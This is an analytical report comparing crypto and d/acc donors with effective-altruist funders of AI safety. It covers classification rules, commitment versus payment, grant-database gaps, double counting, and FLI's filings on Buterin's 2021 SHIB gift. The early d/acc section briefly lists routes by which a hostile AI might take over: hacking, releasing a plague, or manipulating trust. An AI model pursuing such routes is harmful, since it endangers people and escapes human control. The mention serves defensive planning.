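# How d/acc and Crypto Funding Compares in Size with Effective-Altruist AI Safety Funding

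## The two groups of donors and what a yearly total measures

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm, including human extinction. A fairly small number of wealthy donors pay for much of the work outside AI companies and governments. The largest of them come from effective altruism (EA), a movement to direct giving to wherever it does the most good. A smaller and newer group comes from cryptocurrency and d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, coined the term d/acc for speeding up defensive and decentralised technology to make progress safer without central control. Coefficient Giving, the biggest EA funder, alone gives far more each year than the donors who profess d/acc, but the ratio changes greatly with the rule for deciding which dollars belong to which group.

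### What d/acc donors want built

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), while technologists were arguing over "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants nearly all technology to advance faster. He agreed that delay does great harm, but disagreed with e/acc about AI, which he sees as a new type of mind and so unlike earlier inventions. He also disagreed with many AI safety advocates about remedies, because he thinks theirs too often concentrate power in a few hands and hope this turns out well. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", which means that some technologies should come sooner than others. His follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), reduces this to building things that favour defence over attack, without giving central authorities more power.

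Buterin connects the two halves of that instruction. He argues that when attack is easy, people live under constant threat until somebody strong enough to protect them takes over. Small, free communities can hold out if defence is easy, as Switzerland has done behind its mountains. Defensive technology is supposed to give everyone that kind of protection.

Among other things, he wants a pocket air tester that can detect a virus from a single breath. When a new disease appeared, the tester would get a software update, people would put on a mask if their tester beeped, and governments would not have to order lockdowns. He also wants an identity check based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A passport holder could prove to a website that she is a unique citizen of her country without revealing who she is, so the site could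 keep out bots and never collect her name.

Neither of these is AI safety research in the usual sense, which means studying how to make AI systems do what people intend, or how to govern them. Buterin connects them to AI by asking how a hostile AI would take over. It could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, and there is a defence to build against each route. By this reasoning, a grant for air testers reduces the risk from AI. People in AI safety reply that if human-level AI is three years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism he received, and he accepts part of it. He discusses legal liability and a way to switch off most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two, but he regards both as stopgaps that give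 people more time to build the defences.

Cryptocurrency is connected to d/acc partly through shared values and partly by accident. In 2021 Buterin received a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. The proceeds funded CryptoRelief, which began with the Covid emergency in India, and Balvi, which backs open-source work against airborne disease. He also thinks d/acc needs donors more than most technology does, because a tool with no central point of control is hard to charge for. But crypto donors and d/acc donors are not the same group. Plenty of people who grew rich on cryptocurrency have never endorsed d/acc. Anyone can also adopt the label, and Buterin's second essay mentions people who call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE".

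### Who the effective-altruist funders are

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It chooses causes based on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money the problem already attracts, and how much a donation could change. AI is one of about a dozen causes it has chosen.

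For most of its history, Coefficient Giving worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (*The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), so an outsider could treat its grants as Tuna and Moskovitz's money and seldom be wrong. That assumption is less safe now. In the essay announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, across all causes, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. Its former programmes have become funds that outside donors can join. Each fund has its own list of grants, where there used to be one central database, so a total for AI has to be compiled from more than one list.

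Several smaller funders stand in or near the same movement. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, profiles most of them:

- The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund took its place.
- Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them.
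- Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and also gives to animal welfare.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.

Some of the largest donors to AI safety belong to neither group, so the two groups' totals together don't cover all AI safety funding. These donors include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences, which spends the money of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

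The two groups are also less distinct than their names make them sound. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is "a re-branding" of their idea of differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. A donor could hold both views, and which group they are counted in would then depend on the criteria used by the person counting.

### Three rules for sorting a dollar

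Suppose a donor called Mara made her fortune by buying Ethereum's currency early and describes herself as an effective altruist. This year she gives $10 million to a laboratory developing far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light and are on Buterin's list of things worth funding.

Sorting by source, or where the donor's wealth came from, puts Mara's $10 million with the crypto money. Sorting by stated aim, or the philosophy she professes, makes the same $10 million effective-altruist. Sorting by use depends only on what the grant pays for, and the lamps are defensive technology, so the money counts on the d/acc side again. If she had given the $10 million to a university group that studies the inner workings of AI models, sorting by use would have made it ordinary AI safety money, and the results of the other two rules would not have changed.

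One donor like this can change the ratio a lot because one of the groups is small. Suppose, with invented totals, that the EA side gave $400 million and the crypto side $20 million before Mara's gift. Her $10 million would add 2.5% to the EA total or 50% to the crypto total. The ratio would be about 20 to 1 (410 to 20) if she were counted on the EA side, and about 13 to 1 (400 to 30) if she were counted on the crypto side.

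Each rule has a weakness. Sorting by source is factual, at least in principle, but fortunes are mixed, and knowing that a dollar was once a bitcoin doesn't help much to explain why somebody gave it away. Sorting by stated aim comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether d/acc or EA gives more, but it depends on how donors describe themselves, and some don't use any label. Sorting strictly by use avoids the problem of labels, but it would make Coefficient Giving, the largest EA funder, a large funder of defensive technology as well, because its biosecurity grants pay for work such as better detection of new pathogens.

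### What counts as a year's giving

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects around Ethereum, reports in its *d acc market map* that Balvi and Kanro, two of Buterin's funds, have distributed over $400 million. The two figures are not comparable, because the second covers everything Balvi and Kanro have ever distributed rather than a single year. That money went to biosecurity, pandemic prevention and indoor air, and it may include investments as well as gifts.

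Two figures for the same year may measure different things. A commitment is money that a funder has promised or approved, often for several years ahead, while a disbursement is money that has left the funder's account. For example, a funder might award a grant of $30 million, paid in equal parts over three years. It would report $30 million in the first year and nothing in the next two if it counts commitments, or $10 million each year if it counts disbursements. The three-year totals are the same, but the first-year figures differ by a factor of three even though the grantee receives $10 million that year in both cases.

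In 2025, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation. That adds $25.6 million to the 2025 total if the grant is counted in full, or about $8.5 million if it is spread evenly over the three years. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to his new GTR AI Safety Fund over "three to seven years", which Manifund calculates as €7 million to €17 million a year. The gap is widest at the OpenAI Foundation, which by late September 2026 had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Comparing the approved amount with another funder's payments would make the foundation look almost four times as big as it should.

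Errors of this kind do not cancel out over time when a funder is growing. If a funder approves $30 million of three-year grants in one year, $60 million in the next and $120 million in the third, it commits $120 million in the third year but pays out only $70 million ($10 million, $20 million and $40 million on the three sets of grants). Funding for AI safety has been growing fast, so totals of commitments run ahead of what researchers have received. A funder may also pay less than it promised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommendations, which come before payment, and in October 2026 it withdrew one days after announcing it.

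Adding up funders' totals can count the same dollar twice when money is regranted, meaning it is passed to another body or person who makes the final grant. BlueDot, for example, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, and Coefficient Giving is one of its funders, so some dollars appear in both organisations' totals. The same can happen with Lightcone Commons, a grant round that several donors share. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first round, so a donation to that fund can appear in both the fund's accounts and the round's total. Manifund acknowledges the double counting in its own table and thinks it is too small to affect the overall comparison. That is plausible for 2025, when BlueDot made hardly any grants and Lightcone Commons did not exist. It will be less so for 2026, when the first Lightcone round alone should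 come to about $45 million.

An organisation's own spending is separate from its grants. BlueDot has raised $71 million, most of which has not gone out as grants, because the money also has to cover courses, salaries and a campus in San Francisco. A total of what donors gave should include the gift to BlueDot but not BlueDot's payroll, since that would count the same money twice. The distinction matters most for organisations that still run on one very large past donation, because their yearly budgets can be mistaken for yearly donations.

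Equity investments are the hardest item to classify. A funder that buys shares in an AI security company has put money into the field, but it may get the money back with a profit, and an ordinary investor who did the same would not be called a philanthropist. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default donate the shares they receive from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gets an asset of uncertain value. The outlay can be counted as AI funding or as malaria funding, but counting it as both would inflate the total. According to the charity's own page, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. On the crypto side, Gitcoin describes Buterin's funds as vehicles for "scientific investment" as well as direct gifts, and does not divide its $400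 million figure between the two.

### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison covers philanthropic money for work outside the donor's own organisation. It excludes AI companies' internal safety budgets, as well as government programmes except where the text names one. It includes the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a share in an AI company, because the foundation's grants go to outsiders.

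Some funding is hard to classify. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to safety and security research in the UK. This supports outside work, but it is neither cash nor clearly philanthropy, and this comparison follows Manifund in leaving it off the list of funders. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to classify. Its pooled fund of over £27 million has backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each contributed, so the philanthropic part can't be separated from the rest.

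## Grant databases and the tables compiled from them

Many funders publish a list of their grants, which is the easiest place to start looking for a yearly total. An entry usually gives the grant's title, recipient, subject, amount and date. For example, Open Philanthropy's list in mid-2025 included $2,587,634 to the University of California, Berkeley, for computing power for AI safety research, with "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as the subject. Anyone can add up the AI entries for each year, but the total depends on the subject and date the funder's staff chose for each entry, and on which grants they decided to publish and when.

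### How Coefficient Giving publishes its grants

Until mid-2025, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote a web page about most grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted each page, the person who had investigated the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes checked it too. Publication was delayed when the team had a backlog or a recipient wanted to finish a press release or website first.

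The funds' separate lists now have only short entries. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, a database contains "the vast majority" of the fund's grants, and entries typically go up within a few months. Staff sometimes combine similar grants into one entry. In rare cases they leave a grant out because publicity could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective, especially where the politics or the law are sensitive. Recipients can also be late to announce grants, since the funder prefers them to wait until it has paid (Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*).

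An entry is therefore good evidence that a grant exists. A missing entry means little until the year in question is well past.

### The total for 2025

Two of Coefficient Giving's funds matter most for AI. For 2025, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund lists 43 worth $85.0 million. Manifund adds these totals to get the $409 million in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

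That sum includes some money that has little to do with AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the GCR fund pays for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including academic research, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. But some of the money does go to AI work. On the mid-2025 list, Open Philanthropy put an AI safety conference and a Stanford summer programme on transformative AI under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", not under AI. The AI share of the $85.0 million could be anywhere from a small part to nearly all, so the listed AI grants total between $324 million and $409 million.

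Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field and supporting the groups they join). Manifund points out that $351 million is more than the total of all the grants listed for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2025, and concludes that the public database understates Coefficient Giving's AI giving.

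That is probably part of the explanation, but the two numbers may also cover different grants. Some fieldbuilding grants are in the GCR fund, so the $351 million may include grants from both lists. In that case it is $58 million less than their sum, and the difference could be the GCR money that isn't about AI. However, the funder doesn't mention AI policy in its description, though it also funds policy work. If the $351 million excludes policy grants, the full figure is higher. Settling this would require going through the grants one by one, but the answer hardly matters for a comparison with crypto donors. Coefficient Giving's AI figure for 2025 is about $350 million to $410 million, plus any grants it never published.

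Grant counts are less reliable than dollar totals. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the technical AI safety team alone gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. The whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund has only 189 entries for that year. Entries that combine several grants would explain some of the gap, and unpublished grants would explain more.

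Coefficient Giving's lists are unlikely to include gifts from donors it only advises, since that money belongs to the donors. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and it typically helped them with "their independent giving" instead of pooling their money (Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025)). The funder may still count these gifts in the total it says it "directed", which was over $1 billion across all causes in 2025.

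Most of this growth is recent. The AI safety grants on Open Philanthropy's list for 2023 come to about $46 million. Berger's letter also includes a $46 million figure, but it covers only what the technical safety team gave in 2024, when the funder's wider count was $168 million. Comparing the two $46 million figures would therefore make the funder's AI giving look flat from 2023 to 2024.

### The total for 2026

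The public lists are nearly useless for estimating the current year's total. By 1 November 2026, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million, and the GCR fund listed 13, worth $46.3 million, for a combined $287 million. But Coefficient Giving reported committing $352 million to AI work in August alone.

Manifund identified three large grants that were missing. Coefficient Giving had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. It had also approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems even if they try to subvert their safeguards, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. The three grants total at least $240 million, about as much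 as everything on the fund's 2026 list.

Delay seems the most likely reason. Staff sometimes wait for a recipient to announce its grant, but that can't explain the missing entry for Resolution, which announced its grant in July and still wasn't listed three months later. Recipients have announced other large commitments too. Kairos, an organisation that runs AI safety talent programmes, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Such announcements are useful for checking a list, provided the checker first makes sure the grant isn't already on it.

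Some of this money may not reach recipients in 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the award into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and the organisation's computing needs. The Redwood grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, covers three. If Coefficient Giving pays the Redwood and Epoch grants evenly, their combined $138 million will come to about $58 million a year.

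Manifund lists $1 billion as Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving for 2026, a full-year forecast that has to come from the funder itself. The table is right, but Manifund's profile of the funder describes the same $1 billion too broadly, as money for "catastrophic risks", which include pandemics as well as AI. The figure comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, in which Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion "in AI grantmaking" from Good Ventures, plus more from the other donors his organisation advises. In September, Coefficient Giving confirmed that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work, and separately reported that biosecurity had already received more than $150 million that year.

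| Coefficient Giving's figure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team's grants | $46m | $157m | no figure yet |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund, public list | not compared | $324.3m | $240.6m by 1 November |
| GCR Opportunities Fund, public list | not compared | $85.0m | $46.3m by 1 November |
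| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m by September |

When grants are sorted by use, up to $65 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants in the biosecurity row could count as defensive technology.

The $1 billion is a forecast, and the funder's expectations have changed a lot in 2026. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" this year, because staff would spend much of their time creating organisations that could take more money later. By May, Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion across all causes, so AI would make up about half.

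### Changes to years that are already over

The figure for 2025 keeps changing after the end of the year because staff publish some grants late and give them the date of the decision or payment. A grant that appears in autumn 2026 can therefore raise the total for 2025. When Manifund first published its Bulletin in summer 2026, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 184 grants for 2025. By November it listed 189.

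Totals can also fall. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund infers that staff had changed the dates of some grants or moved them to other categories. The combined AI figure for 2025 would be unchanged if the $12 million moved to the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, but would be $12 million lower if the money moved to the biosecurity fund or to another year.

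Dates matter more when grants are large. According to Smith, Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. If the grant had been dated two months later, it would have counted toward 2026 instead of 2025. Only a few AI safety funders gave that much in all of 2025. Long grants also distort the totals for older years, such as the $11 million over five years that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2021.

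Smaller funders' lists have worse gaps. The public database for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million since 2017, while the fund's payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. In October 2026, staff added seven grants from early in the year, and the fund's recorded total for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million within two weeks. For 2025, however, the chart and the database both show 20 grants worth $1,156,340.

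In the discussion of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), which compiles grants across effective altruism's causes, one commenter thought the newest year's data "too noisy" to support an opinion, because so much depends on whether an organisation publishes its grants early or late in the year. The safest year to compare is therefore the last full one, once at least several months have passed since it ended. At the end of 2026 that is 2025, even though much has changed since.

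### How far Manifund's table moved in a few months

The Bulletin has one row for each funder. Manifund adds up the grants if the funder publishes a list, and otherwise uses whatever it can find, including job advertisements, forum posts and private conversations. The table therefore mixes recorded grants with recommendations, targets and guesses, and Manifund describes its numbers as "often best guesses based on public info". For instance, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million for 2026 is an estimate based on a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, with more to come. By 1 November, the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants.

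Readers can directly compare the summer and November guesses for 2026 giving in nine rows to see how much they changed. Nobody can check the guesses against actual giving yet.

| Funder | Summer 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | $1,000m | none |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | $250m | none |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350m | $200m | −43% |
| Macroscopic | $100m | $100m | none |
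| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $30m | $64m | +113% |
| Lightcone Commons | $20m | $45m | +125% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20m | $20m | none |
| BlueDot Impact | $4m | $11m | +175% |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | +33% |
| Sum of these rows | $1,780m | $1,698m | −5% |

The total barely changed, which makes the table look more accurate than it is. Longview's row fell by $150 million while four other rows rose by a combined $68 million, so the errors partly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the changes add up to $218 million, or 12% of the summer total. That share rises to 28% if Coefficient Giving's unchanged $1 billion is excluded from the total.

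New information about the funders explains only some of the revisions. SFF's figure rose because the fund published the recommendations from its main 2026 round, which came to far more than the fund had forecast. Longview's figure fell because Manifund changed its method, so the drop may not reflect any change in Longview's giving. In the summer, Manifund doubled the first-half growth in a running total on Longview's website. By November it was using a $200 million target from hiring materials that Longview had since taken down.

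A row that didn't change may still be inaccurate. Manifund's estimate for Schmidt Sciences is still $20 million, but Schmidt Sciences hasn't published the totals for its 2026 calls for proposals, so Manifund had nothing to correct the estimate with. Comparing the two versions also can't uncover mistakes they share, such as leaving out grants that funders never make public.

The summer table also omitted the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries. The November table included it, with an expected $100 million for 2026. Only Longview's revision was larger. Adding this $100 million to the $218 million raises the total movement to 18% of the summer figure.

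The figures for 2025 changed much less. Coefficient Giving's rose from $400 million to $409 million, and SFF's stayed at $35 million. Manifund's own total stayed at $6 million, although the number of grants listed fell from 234 to 144, apparently because the later version counts each project only once.

As a rough rule, it is reasonable to allow for an error of a few per cent in a large funder's public grants for a finished year, and roughly 10% to 20% in the expected total for all funders in the current year. The current-year figure for a single smaller funder could easily be wrong by a factor of two. These errors are tolerable for the comparison with crypto donors. A 20% error in the EA total would turn a ratio of 20 to 1 into 16 to 1 or 24 to 1, a smaller change than Mara's $10 million caused in the invented example earlier.

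### What is in Trace

Manifund has also built Trace, a searchable database of individual grants. When it launched in August 2026, it contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November it had grown to $3.5 billion, in over 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. The average grant was about $620,000 at launch, but the grants added since then average around $1.75 million, so fairly few large entries account for most of the growth.

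Trace covers many years of grants, so its total can't be compared with anyone's yearly giving. It also includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes, because its compilers imported the lists of Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. To separate these grants, users have to rely on subject tags. An AI system assigned most of the tags, and Manifund (2026) warns that they "may be inaccurate".

For funders that don't report their donations, the compilers enter a lump sum and mark it as an estimate. This is reasonable because leaving a funder out amounts to guessing that it gave nothing, which is often the worst guess available. But a large entry may then rest on little evidence. For example, only 9% of the $47 million that Trace lists for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) consists of individual grants.

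Trace is most useful for finding out whether a particular grant exists and who else supports the same recipient. Calculating a yearly total from it takes more work, which includes removing the estimates, checking the tags on the largest grants, and looking for duplicates. Duplicates can occur because Trace's sources overlap. They include both SFF and the personal donations of Jaan Tallinn, who was SFF's main funder, as well as both the grants list and the tax filings of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk.

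### Removing money that appears twice

Duplicates of this kind occur whenever one funder in a table gives to another. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the LTFF, which made $6.67 million in grants that year. A table that lists both amounts adds up to $9.77 million, but researchers and projects received only $6.67 million, assuming the LTFF passed on all of the $3.1 million that year.

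When the transfers between rows are known, subtracting them from the sum of all the rows gives the amount the field received. A compiler can subtract a transfer from either the donor's row or the recipient's without changing the total, but the choice affects the comparison between groups. Because the question here is whose money it is, the $3.1 million should stay with Open Philanthropy, and the LTFF's row should be reduced to the $3.57 million that came from elsewhere.

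Pooled funds such as the UK's Alignment Project are harder to divide by backer, because most of the backers haven't published their shares. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund grew from just over £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million, as AISTOF and several others joined the first backers. The 60 projects in its first round include one at LawZero, a nonprofit that AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a safer kind of AI system.

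OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution to the Alignment Project at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. At that exchange rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million. A table that lists $7.5 million for OpenAI's outside grants and $36 million for the Alignment Project would total $43.5 million, which counts OpenAI's contribution twice and should be reduced by $7.5 million.

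That leaves £21.4 million, or about $29 million, from everyone else. Some of it comes from Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, which have their own rows in the Bulletin, and some comes from governments and companies without rows. Subtracting only OpenAI's share would therefore count the Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF money twice, while leaving out the Alignment Project entirely would omit the money from those governments and companies. The correct amount to add to the table is between zero and $29 million. Manifund avoids double counting in the Bulletin by not giving the project a row, whereas Trace draws on data from both UK AISI and Schmidt Sciences.

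Money can pass through more than two layers. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the project's partners, helps to administer OpenAI's contribution. The same dollar could therefore appear in a record of OpenAI's giving, in Renaissance's accounts, in UK AISI's list of awards and in the accounts of the university that spends it.

Recipients' fundraising totals can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, received during 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The $30 million is already part of those funders' giving, so a compiler should not add it again. Some of CSET's contribution may have originally come from Coefficient Giving, which has also supported CSET.

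Most of the known transfers are between EA funders or between them and the organisations they support, so leaving the duplicates in would overstate EA funding. The effect is small for 2025, since Coefficient Giving alone accounts for $409 million of the roughly $566 million in the Bulletin's column.

### Donors without a row

A table can also be wrong because it omits a funder, and this is the larger problem for crypto money. The Bulletin doesn't mention Vitalik Buterin or his funds Balvi and Kanro, partly because it covers AI safety and leaves out biosecurity grants, including Coefficient Giving's. Trace's list of sources doesn't include Balvi or Kanro either.

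FLI appears in the Bulletin only under "Not included", a section of short notes below the main profiles. FLI's list for 2025, published in July 2026, has eight grants worth $7.08 million. That is more than Manifund's $6 million or the LTFF's $1.2 million, both of which have a row. The same section mentions the Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The fund once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund thinks this money never materialised, and the announcement has disappeared from the fund's website.

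Manifund made the Bulletin mainly for people looking for grants, places to donate or jobs in grantmaking, so it doesn't need to cover every donor. But anyone who used it to compare EA with crypto would find an almost complete figure for EA and none for crypto. Effective altruists traditionally publish their grants, which compilers can use to build tables, while a donor who sends cryptocurrency directly to a laboratory may leave no entry in any grants database.

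An estimate by Coefficient Giving, itself a funder, suggests that the tables miss other money too. In October 2025, it put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety and security received from philanthropists in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The known figures for 2024 total roughly $245 million: Coefficient Giving committed $168 million, SFF gave $41 million, Longview directed at most about $30 million, and the LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million. The factor of 20 is approximate, and the estimate may use a broader definition of AI safety, but rounding alone can't easily explain a gap of $200 million or more. Some of the gap may be private giving that never reaches a public list.

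A table of yearly grants also doesn't show the size of a very large gift that an organisation spends slowly. Buterin gave cryptocurrency to FLI in 2021, but even if FLI had a row in the Bulletin, its entry for 2025 would show only the $7.08 million that FLI granted to others that year.

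## Audited accounts and tax filings: the Future of Life Institute's crypto gift

FLI's list of 2025 grants totals $7.08 million, but its accounts for the same year show $26.7 million in grants and $46.2 million in total spending. Almost all of the money seems to come from the cryptocurrency that Buterin gave FLI in 2021. FLI's accounts and tax returns since then show where much of that gift went and why people can honestly quote very different figures for it.

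### What accounts and tax returns add to a grants list

US tax-exempt organisations with at least $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets must file a full Form 990 every year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which also lists figures from FLI's returns. The form covers income, spending, assets, top salaries and the largest contractors, and it names grant recipients in the United States. Audited accounts contain much of the same information in less detail, but an outside accountant has checked them.

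Audited accounts and tax filings both include spending that isn't a grant. In 2024, FLI paid Mithril Security $1.45 million for "compute security" research and development, according to the copy of its tax return on Siviq, a website for nonprofit filings. That payment might count as defensive technology if funding is sorted by use, but it wouldn't be on a list of grants because Mithril was a contractor. The documents also show how much money an organisation has left and, sometimes, who supplied it.

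Tax returns also involve delays and give little detail. The tax authority received the 2022 return of the Future of Life Foundation, an FLI affiliate that sets up new organisations, on 17 November 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*. Returns describe each grant's purpose in a few words, with no code for AI safety. FLI's largest US grant in 2024, $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, appears as a single line covering four organisations and some university research on nuclear war, so the return doesn't show how much went to AI. For grants abroad, the return gives only regional totals, such as $665,111 for sub-Saharan Africa.

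Buterin's gift is hard to trace mainly because affiliates file separately. When one affiliate gives money to another, the transfer appears as a grant on the first's return and as a donation on the second's, even if the same people control both accounts.

### From $666 million to about $500 million

FLI began 2021 with $2.4 million and recorded $670.5 million in contributions that year. Of those contributions, $665.9 million was noncash, according to Intellispect, another site that copies tax returns. The noncash portion was Buterin's gift of Shiba Inu coins (SHIB).

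US accounting rules value a donated asset at its market price when it arrives. SHIB's market price applies to small trades, and FLI had an enormous amount to sell. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports a paper value of $1.2 billion for the even larger batch that Buterin gave to CryptoRelief at about the same time. The price of SHIB then fell by 33%, and the head of the exchange Crypto.com expected the coins to raise much less than their paper value because the market was too thin to absorb them.

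FLI had the same difficulty. It lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which would reduce the gift to about $542 million. It lost another $90.0 million on sales in 2022, but nobody outside FLI can tell how much of that came from leftover coins rather than other investments. If it all came from coins, the gift raised only about $452 million. FLI had sold or passed on nearly all its digital assets by the end of 2022, when it held just $28,400 of them. About $500 million is a fair estimate of the gift's value when sold.

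Very little of this reached outside organisations in the first year. FLI made three US grants in 2021, worth $13.4 million in total, and ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million. The largest grant was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". Another $3.25 million went to the Improve the News Foundation, which a 2022 return lists as an FLI affiliate. The remaining $120,000 went to The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit.

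### The $373 million in "grants" in 2022

FLI's net assets then fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million in 2022. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 record $372.7 million in "grants to charitable organizations" that year, $150.8 million in investment losses, and $6.3 million in spending on its own programmes and administration, partly offset by $4.4 million in interest and dividends.

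The $372.7 million is eight times the total of the AI safety grants on Open Philanthropy's list for 2023, but the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) puts the year's expenditure at $4.4 million, in a table with no line for grants. The report's selection of five grants totals $3.7 million.

Data sites that copy FLI's returns name some of the recipients. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists them with their amounts, but it gives the wrong years. It dates a $162.6 million grant to the Lightcone Foundation to 2025, although Lightcone's own return records exactly the same sum as income in 2022. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts five US grants in 2022 and four in 2023, and gives the percentage change in their total from 2023 to 2024. Only one way of dividing Kindora's undated grants between the two years fits those numbers, and it gives this breakdown for 2022:

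| Recipient | Amount in 2022 | What the filings show |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6m | Affiliate; passed on $10m and kept the rest |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0m | Affiliate; spent nothing that year |
| Improve the News Foundation | $3.0m | Affiliate; works on access to unbiased news |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1.1m | Launched Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project |
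| Good Ventures Foundation | $0.2m | Fellowships for machine learning researchers |
| No named recipient | $180.9m | Unknown |
| Total | $372.7m | |

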